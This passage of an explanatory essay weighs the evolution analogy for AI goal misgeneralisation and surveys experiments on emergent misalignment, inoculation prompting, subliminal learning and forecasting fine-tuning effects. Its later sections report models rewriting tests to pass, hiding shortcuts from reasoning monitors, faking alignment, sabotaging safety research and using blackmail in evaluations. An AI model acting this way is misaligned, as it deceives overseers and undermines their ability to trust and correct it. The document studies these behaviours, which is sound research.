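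Sotala thinks natural selection gave humans a collection of drives instead of one goal. Some are close to reproduction, such as the desire for children, and others are far from it, such as the desire to make art. If nothing consistently trained humans to aim at fitness, it is not surprising that they don't. Developers can reward one thing from the start, so Sotala would expect them to do better at instilling the goal they intend.

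This objection changes the wording of the premise more than its substance. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, replied that what a winning position in Go looks like also depends on the opponent, just as what surviving and reproducing looks like depends on the dangers. The rest of the argument can start from the claim that reproductive success determined which traits spread, which doesn't require selection to have aimed at anything.

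Gao also thinks the argument works without a single target, as long as some drives are abstract, meaning that they leave the individual to work out what to do. The drive to breathe is at one extreme because it is hard to separate from the act, while curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other. Someone could have watched humans for 100,000 years without seeing them eradicate a disease. Then people with the same motives as before learned how diseases work, manufactured medicines on a huge scale, set up international bodies and eliminated smallpox.

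Sotala accepts that unchanged drives can produce very different behaviour. He denies that this supports the strong conclusion, because people of almost any period would have understood the campaign against smallpox and might have cheered it on. Modern readers can follow the motives of characters in Homer. He thinks that if an AI's drives carried over to new circumstances in the same way, we would generally be happy with the result.

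The smallpox example shows that a goal can explain behaviour that nobody could have predicted from past behaviour. But a person from ancient times who was told about the campaign would approve of it because she shares the motives behind it. Sotala's reassurance therefore holds only if training has already given the AI motives that people share, which is the point in dispute.

### Human numbers and human motives

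Jacob Cannell rejects the second premise. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that humans are one of natural selection's greatest successes. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out, and he knows of none.

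The lack of ruins is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, no other species has built cities, so none has had the chance to fail in this way. Cannell also concedes that people wouldn't be here to discuss the question if their own ancestors had died out.

His critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species suffers, rather than large numbers as such. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than other members of the species, but everyone's offspring fall by 0.1% for each 1% of the population that carries it. Before the gene appears, each individual leaves one descendant on average. When half the population carries it, carriers leave 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 and the others leave 0.95. The gene is still spreading, even though both groups are shrinking. Once everyone has it, the population falls by 5.5% a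 generation.

Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans score well on any reasonable one. He likened human extinction caused by AI to a score of zero, and humans score far above that. One critic objected that if we call whatever a process produces its target, no process can ever miss. The objection is sound as far as goals are concerned, because a high population is evidence of what people's behaviour has led to so far but doesn't establish what they were trying to achieve.

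Katja Grace, another AI researcher, suggests a broader standard, in which natural selection favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, whether genes, ideas or tools. By that standard, a species that might spread to other galaxies is doing very well. But almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and gather resources. As one of Grace's readers pointed out, it would be much easier to be optimistic about AI if developers wanted only survival and expansion from it.

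Birth rates are better evidence about motives. *A lot of people want kids*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, the number fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer. Sperm banks also pay their donors, whereas men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay to donate.

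A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, still above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable. The commenter also expected groups with many children to replace those with few. Suppose two groups start out the same size, one with three children per woman and the other with 1.5. If their children stay in the group and have as many children as their parents did, the first group will outnumber the second by 16 to 1 after four generations.

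This correction is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Another commenter argued that the differences between such groups are mostly cultural, and children can leave the culture they were born into. Even if the correction works, it replaces the people who had few children without changing what any of them wanted. The nearest equivalent for AI is to discard a model and train another, which developers can do only while they remain in control.

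People do want children, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers the hope that AIs might likewise care about us a little. It responds with a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents would be delighted once the treatment had proved itself, and conclude that parents love their children, not their genes. An AI that valued kindness the way these parents value their genes might eventually pursue something as different from kindness as the treated child's molecular machinery is from DNA.

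They are probably right about the parents, but this is less clearly a failure by the standard of natural selection. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that all the genes selection ever acted on in animals were made of DNA. That history doesn't determine whether the criterion was copies of DNA or copies of any molecule that does the same job. Developers, by contrast, can say what they meant, so if an AI's goal fits the training examples but differs from what they intended, the goal is mistaken, and they may be able to correct it.

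The second premise therefore still holds as a claim about motives. Most people don't try to maximise their genetic fitness, even though they could do far more for it. This supports the weak conclusion, but it doesn't establish that their behaviour has been disastrous by the standard of genetic fitness.

### The comparison with childhood learning

Quintin Pope objects to the third premise. He argues that natural selection selected a learning process and a set of innate rewards, such as pleasure at sweet tastes, rather than people's values directly. Each person then acquired values through that process and those rewards while growing up. If we knew exactly how someone's brain learned and what had happened to her, we could ignore her evolutionary history when predicting what she valued. Gradient descent is more like learning in a child's brain than like natural selection, because both gradient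 descent and learning change the working system itself.

Pope compares a child born in a city today to a fresh copy of a system trained on different data, because her brain learns in the city from the beginning. On this view, the human past and present don't correspond to training and deployment, and it is no surprise that she behaves unlike her ancestors. His point is weaker for people who first got modern contraception as adults and used it, since most of their learning was already over.

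Pope expects a person's values to resemble the experiences she has found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without any, and Pope doubts that great power would change this. But he doesn't claim that people end up valuing reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed a member of their family. So childhood learning also supports the weak conclusion, because what people come to value differs from the reward that shaped their values. The difference is less worrying in this case, since we approve of the person who refuses.

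In 2022, Pope estimated that human learning should provide about 60% of our evidence on how training shapes values, evolution about 4%, and other sources the rest. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. He favoured human learning over evolution partly because there are billions of people to study, while human evolution happened only once. But those people provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all share much the same inherited learning process and nearly all grew up among other people.

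Pope also argues that natural selection had almost no chance of making people want genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. But language models can explain both genetic fitness and what their developers want.

A critic replied that our ancestors did understand grandchildren. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have served their fitness much better than the mixture of desires they had, yet selection didn't produce people who cared about that above all. So understanding a concept isn't enough to make it a mind's goal. Gradient descent still differs from evolution in a way that supports Pope. Each brain learns its own idea of a grandchild, and genes have no simple way to attach a desire to it, whereas gradient descent can adjust the weights that represent a concept and the weights that use it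 in the same step. This gives developers a better chance than natural selection had, but experiments on AI are needed to show how reliably they can use it.

Pope has a separate explanation for the sudden rise in human abilities. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives as culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. AI training has no similar store of lost learning to recover, because each step builds on the last. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI abilities.

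He does think AI could advance very quickly by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data. But he expects these to be less abrupt and to let developers experiment along the way. If he is right, we can learn little from the human case about how sudden the change will be. We could still learn from it what happens to a mind's goals once it has many more options, however it gets them.

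### The comparison with breeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better model of AI training than natural selection is, because people choose what to breed for. Nobody was trying to make humans care about fitness in new circumstances. A developer who wants an AI to pursue some goal can train it on cases where that goal leads to different actions than other goals it might learn instead, such as CoinRun levels where the coin has been moved. Christiano also thinks that making an AI accept correction is more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about something complicated.

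He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to be corrected. He thinks these humans would quite likely stay friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only at a level of ability far beyond today's. This is a forecast, though the farm foxes suggest that breeders can change an animal's temperament within several generations.

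The January 2026 essay that proposed selective breeding as the better analogy also gives the example of dogs. Over about 10,000 years with humans, dogs have evolved smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. Developers also have some advantages over breeders, because they don't have to wait for a useful mutation and the networks they train can represent ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genes don't encode.

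Superintelligent dogs could still be dangerous, according to the essay. They might prefer ideal owners of their own making to the humans they have, and might neglect or even kill humanity while filling the world with those owners. The essay suggests breeding for intelligence and good values together, with frequent checks. For AI, that would mean improving a model's behaviour alongside its abilities instead of leaving it until the end.

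A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, objected that breeding controls only the traits that someone checks. Tigers' prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against bright orange fur, even though it is obvious to animals with different eyes. Breeders who wanted the look of a pug also got its breathing problems. An AI can vary in many more ways than a dog can, so the staff member expects more and worse surprises.

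A critic replied that this argument treats everything developers don't check as free to vary, when neural networks tend to learn simple functions. The staff member accepted that the tendency is real but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. The tiger and the pug are both good examples of unintended effects, but they don't show how often such effects are dangerous, and the pug's breathing problems are easy for its owner to notice.

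A more serious difficulty is that no breeder has tested an animal in the position that an advanced AI might occupy. A dog that is gentle with its owner has never had the option of ruling her. Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses an analogy to make this point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a ruler gives his general only one new soldier a day, so that the army never grows suddenly. On some day a coup would still succeed for the first time, and every earlier test of the general will have taken place when he couldn't have seized power.

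Developers could try to stage the situation, but a capable system might not believe it. One commenter compared this to testing what a person would do as emperor of the galaxy. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the tests and the later use come from different distributions.

This is a good reason not to treat gentle dogs, or well-behaved chatbots, as proof that a much more powerful system would be safe. But it isn't evidence that such a system would be dangerous. A general who has been loyal for years may stay loyal when he has enough soldiers for a coup. To predict that he won't, we would need a reason to think he wanted power all along, or that having it would change him.

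### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor match for AI training, and tries to rebuild the argument without it. He imagines a minor deity called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted each of them to spread their genes about as well as possible. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, tested the design in Africa, made some adjustments and left. In this story, the genome corresponds to the developers' code, a human life to a training run, and an adult to the trained model.

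When Ev returns today, much of her work is still in place. People like sweet food, avoid injury and enjoy sex. But she would be surprised by ice cream, by people who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games, and by how much some people care about the position of Jupiter. She might be more surprised that people alter her design by taking drugs to reduce their appetite or improve their attention, and hormones to prevent pregnancy.

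Byrnes thinks the surprises come from people's combined abilities to generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those they keep. Together, these abilities let people keep learning without an outside teacher and keep changing the world they live in. The learners themselves cause the distribution shift, so a designer can't list the new situations beforehand. He expects advanced AIs to have all three abilities. He says Pope's account of culture covers how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they judge and build on them.

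One of his readers answered that many of the priorities Ev gave people survived the change. Cars didn't exist when Ev tested her design, but people try not to be hit by them because avoiding injury was a high priority then and still is. If training gave "don't kill humans" a similar priority, an AI might do many strange things but still not kill humans. Another reader noted that developers tell models what they want in far more detail than Ev could convey with a handful of crude drives.

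Byrnes replies that we don't yet know whether an AI's obedience or kindness would survive the repeated changes its own learning would bring. He accepts that developers, unlike Ev, can examine a model's internals and needn't leave it unsupervised for 100,000 years. He leans towards pessimism, but presents this as a judgement and not as something the story proves.

The story improves on the original argument because it answers Pope's objection that selection acted on a learning process. Ev also designed a learning process, and she was still surprised. But the story supports only the claim about predictability, and only for someone who knows as little as Ev did. The surprises aren't all bad, either. Byrnes says we can imagine her delighted or appalled by what she finds, since she is fictional and he never settled exactly what she wanted.

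### One training run or the whole of development

The philosopher William MacAskill made several of these objections together in a review of the 2025 book. His basic point is the same as Christiano's, that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He then lists four things that they can do and evolution couldn't:

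- watch an AI's behaviour in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose its faults;
- shape an individual mind in detail during training, instead of choosing among randomly varied genomes;
- look inside the AI with interpretability tools, at least to a limited extent;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded strongly.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the book. Gillen reads the comparison with evolution as being only about what a single training run produces. It shows, in his view, that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. He says the book adds separate premises that some complications are hard to detect and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built further AIs. Several of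 the differences MacAskill cites involve people examining a model and changing its training, so Gillen treats them as replies to these premises rather than to the comparison.

One critic thought very few readers would understand the book this way. If the comparison covers only gradient descent on a fixed set of data, the critic said, the book should have explained how it relates to real development, in which people look at intermediate results and make changes. Gillen answered that a general audience didn't need this spelled out, because a reader who accepts that strange goals are hard to detect and that fixes often fail can work out what will happen when developers look for problems.

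Which of them has read the book correctly matters little for the strong conclusion. If the comparison covers all of development, MacAskill's four differences count directly against it. If it covers one training run, it can show that the run may produce unexpected goals, but not that developers will fail to notice or correct them. Gillen's other premises would have to establish that failure, and evolution is poor evidence for those premises because nobody was inspecting early humans and adjusting their drives.

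Bensinger also denies that the book's argument is simply that we will fail because evolution did. In his restatement, which leaves out evolution, training for success produces many internal forces that happen to balance out to good behaviour in training. He says today's models show signs of such conflicting forces. He adds that developers' repairs tend to hide problems instead of removing their causes, so a model may behave well until, for example, a user switches to Portuguese.

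This version is easier to test because its second and third steps are claims about AI systems that people can study. MacAskill replied that he doesn't see how anyone can be sure that all the work developers might do, including work done with AI's help, won't be enough. He still regards the risk of AI takeover as very important and has put it between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition.

### How much one case can show

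Yudkowsky calls human evolution "the only case we know about" in which an optimisation process produced a general intelligence. He expects critics to dismiss this case by citing differences between evolution and AI training, such as the limited information that can pass through the genome. He advises being sceptical of these critics unless they present other dangers as serious. But even if the comparison survives their objections, a single case is limited evidence.

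Suppose some unknown fraction of the processes that produce general intelligence also produce goals that diverge from the selection criterion. Before looking at any cases, we treat every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. If humans are the first case and their goals diverge, the average rises to two thirds, though there is still a one in four chance that the true fraction is below one half. These figures depend on the starting assumption, and they treat AI training as a random draw from the same group as human evolution, which Pope and Christiano would dispute.

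Selected systems other than humans also support the weak conclusion. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, and agents trained to reach the coin in the game CoinRun ran past it when it was moved. Neither is a general intelligence, but both pursue something that only accompanied success in the past. Given these cases and the human one, it would be surprising if every advanced AI wanted exactly what its training rewarded.

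It isn't clear whether the human case supports the strong conclusion or counts against it. If catastrophe means the loss of nearly everything the criterion measured, humans haven't produced one, since their genes are more numerous than ever. Counting them as a case without a catastrophe would lower the same estimate from one half to one third. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the process isn't over, and that technology will move people further from genetic fitness. They may be right, but then the catastrophe is part of their forecast and can't also be evidence for it.

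Someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction could not have predicted that people would use condoms. But someone who also knew that people enjoy sex, and that children are a lot of work, might well have expected people to separate sex from having children as soon as they could. The human case therefore counts strongly against forecasting a system's goals from the selection criterion alone, but much less against forecasting them from a good description of the system's drives.

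Soares admits his view is awkward to test. Language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but he doesn't count this as evidence against him. He says chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this is no reason to think chimpanzees with enhanced minds would be more willing to give up hunger for the sake of fitness. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which levels. He expects most people who doubt him now to keep doubting until it is too late, because he thinks they have already seen most of the warning signs they will get.

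## Experiments where the same outputs were trained and different behaviour followed

Researchers can repeat a language model's fine-tuning with one condition changed, which they can't do with human evolution. They train models on the same outputs but vary the requests, the reasoning or the starting weights, then check whether the models later behave differently. If the outputs favoured in training were enough to tell us everything a model had learned, the models would behave alike.

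### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

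One comparison dataset kept the requests but paired them with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second comparison shows that the insecure code alone didn't determine what the model learned.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching requests made a difference because they give an innocent reason for the insecure code. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a security hole into half of its answers and a well-meaning one into 1% of them. Each unexplained hole then favours the malicious assistant by a likelihood ratio of 50. If a teacher asked for the hole, both would supply it, and the ratio would be about one. The results look as if gradient descent did something similar, though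 it doesn't calculate these ratios.

The teaching requests didn't remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they worded the questions like requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. For GPT-4o, the effect was only 0.3%.

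### Permission to misbehave

Two groups turned this idea into a training method, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Developers instruct the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted behaviour, but leave the responses as they are. They drop the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated requests. When the training prompts also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the same answers produced a model that replied in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals, the model replied in Spanish and almost never in capitals. Someone who saw only the training answers couldn't have predicted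 which of the three models would result.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a softmax, the gradient step raises the logit of the trained word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If p for a Spanish word is 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces this factor from 0.999 to 0.1, a cut of about nine tenths. Some of the remaining change may also depend on the instruction being there.

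The instruction has to describe the behaviour. For the insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, though the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that left out the errors did not. Tan and colleagues found that training a model on seemingly harmless expressions of unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment, and that the "evil assistant" prompt reduced it.

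Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating by training a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse.

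Both groups trained models to imitate fixed answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks, some of which a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be more aligned than they were. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks this link. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

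In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a similar result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, running each condition five times. They then evaluated whether it would, for example, use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. Models that had learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned. Models whose training prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated in training, but in the evaluations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so the result may depend on the model or the set-up.

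A model trained with an inoculation prompt can learn to cheat almost only when the prompt is present. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Countdown arithmetic puzzle as two files, one containing the problem and the other a test of the answer. The model could edit both, so it could pass by rewriting the test. The reward depended almost entirely on passing, while the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an instruction to exploit the loophole. It did so nearly every time the instruction was present, and almost never once they removed it. It also solved fewer puzzles correctly early in training, and only partly recovered.

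### Where the protection fails

Misbehaviour that disappears when the inoculation prompt is removed can return under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with various system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a user's message. Even "You are a direct, honest assistant" led to misaligned answers. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

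Their oddest result came from training on 90 innocuous personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When the researchers asked a trained model its name and requested the same format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" greatly reduced this rate in nine runs out of ten when the researchers tested without the prompt. But when they put it back, those models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect.

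Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt put back after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the wrong answers it trained on, and 21.6% if another model had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning itself.

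Inoculation prompts are in ordinary English, so users can type them. Africa and Holmes tested models trained with an improved version of inoculation prompting. In most of their main tests, typing the prompt produced misaligned answers between 12% and 32% of the time. They then replaced the prompt with a new entry in the model's vocabulary and removed that entry before deployment, so no user could type it. For a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English prompt now led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time instead of 32%. Africa and Holmes think the harmful behaviour is still in the model but users can't easily trigger it.

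Mixing in good data can also hide misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code. As with the label in the two-policy experiment, a small change in context made the model behave very differently.

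Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission to cheat before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it.

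### Honest answers that taught cheating

Inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) removed one instead. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. It cheated 28% of the time. They then collected 146 honest responses, using an AI judge and manual checks to exclude any cheating.

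They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. The model then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A copy trained on honest responses, with the instruction left in, cheated less.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning before the final answers, which was often about the tests even though the answers themselves were honest. Half of the responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was incorrect. In one, the model considered adding a workaround for incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct solution first. An instruction to pass the tests at any cost naturally prompts such reasoning. Once the researchers removed the instruction, training made the model more likely to reason this way unprompted, and a model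 that often thinks about how to pass an incorrect test will sometimes cheat.

This supports Turner's 2022 argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. But the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to imitate, so anyone who read more than the final answers could have seen a warning in the training data. One reader pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning is different from strengthening the hidden computation that produced an answer. In principle, training could make the same words more likely through a different computation. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have helped show how much the reasoning mattered.

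Training on honest responses from GPT-4o-mini made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, probably because those two cheated so often to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. The experiment used only one kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think the effect explains why leading models cheat today.

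Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Starting weights

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers. This raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to about 60%. The effect occurred only between models with a shared origin, so training on the same numbers could change one model's preferences but not another's.

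A short calculation suggests why the origin matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change Δ in its weights. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards or away from the teacher, we multiply the two directions together:

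Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

The right side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. This means a small enough step never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, and normally moves them partly in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the student had started with unrelated weights, the calculation wouldn't apply, and there would be no particular reason for the student to move towards the teacher.

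Azarbal and colleagues used this to check their explanation. Their honest responses came from GPT-4o-mini, so a purely subliminal effect should not have carried over to models with different origins. The effect of leaving out the instruction did carry over, although it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation prompts can block subliminal learning.

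Starting weights also affect what a model learns from a flawed reward. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their puzzles by reinforcement learning alone, it didn't learn to cheat. When they first fine-tuned it on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats, the same reinforcement learning produced a model that cheated in 96% of its attempts. When they removed the cheats before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly cheated even after training on the cheats. The reward was the same in all these runs, so a forecaster would also have needed to know the starting model and what it had already learned.

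### How regular the effects are

Training outputs alone aren't enough to predict what a model will learn, because the context, the reasoning and the starting weights also matter. One could conclude that training is unpredictable, or that many of these effects are regular enough for developers to learn and use.

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect the model better when used for inoculation. The correlations in four settings were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. Developers can therefore test instructions on the untrained model to choose one for training. This method failed in a fifth setting, because the untrained model ignored all the instructions. Small changes of wording can also matter. When the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked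 much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

A model's earlier training can make an otherwise meaningless prompt work for inoculation. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. They also taught the model that a character called Alice writes in capitals, but "You are Alice" was much less effective than an instruction to use capitals.

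In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used context to get better behaviour from biased data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each with a label describing its slant, such as "strong progressive". After training, they gave the model a label it hadn't seen, "unbiased". It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for a model trained on the same articles with the labels shuffled. The correct labels helped, but the model was still less even-handed than the original, which had scored 82.0%.

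They also trained models with a reward that favoured agreeing with users' wrong answers to addition problems. Labels described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label described a strict evaluator, models trained with correct labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. But three of the nine runs with correct labels failed to learn the distinction, so the average would have been a poor forecast for any single run.

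Jose and Stastny's documents also worked as intended when they taught a new link. In one experiment, the documents associated cheating with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. The documents failed when they had to replace an existing link between cheating and misconduct. This suggests that developers can predict the effects of adding an association more reliably than those of trying to override one, though the evidence comes from a single model.

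All these methods require developers to know roughly what they want to prevent or encourage, which Wichers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of inoculation. The general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked for insecure code, cheating and unusual tastes, but few developers would have thought to use it on a dataset about recorder solos unless they already knew that the data could cause misalignment. To discover such side effects before training, they would need methods that predict them from the data or the model's internals.

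## Forecasting behaviour from training data and from a model's internals

How well the result of a training run can be forecast depends on which result is being predicted. Forecasts of a model's performance on its training task are already useful. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's final performance from a description of the dataset and measurements from a short trial run. Over more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, this worked better than stopping each run early and extrapolating.

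Memorisation is also fairly predictable. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise. It uses the model's initial loss on a passage and how quickly the model learns it, estimated from a single gradient step. The classifier needs results from only one earlier fine-tuning run, and it also worked on other subjects, model families and model sizes.

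Both forecasts concern things that training acts on directly. Side effects, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, are harder to predict because the loss doesn't measure them.

### Forecasts from reading the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions about the side effects of fine-tuning. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular fault more common than harmless training would. They measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. In one question about flattery, a financial adviser asks whether it would be "a bold and smart move" to put all their savings into high-risk investments. The bad answer praises the adviser's instinct.

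Leading AI models did little better than guess when they read a sample of the data and gave a probability that the fault would increase. Their score was how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than poor self-knowledge.

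A method that broke the problem into parts scored 0.801. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports harmful patterns, and a second model uses the report to score how consistently the data push towards each fault. A simple formula combines the score for the fault being predicted with the dataset's highest score for any fault, how often the fault increased in earlier runs, and how often the model already chose the bad answers. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets that weren't used in the fitting.

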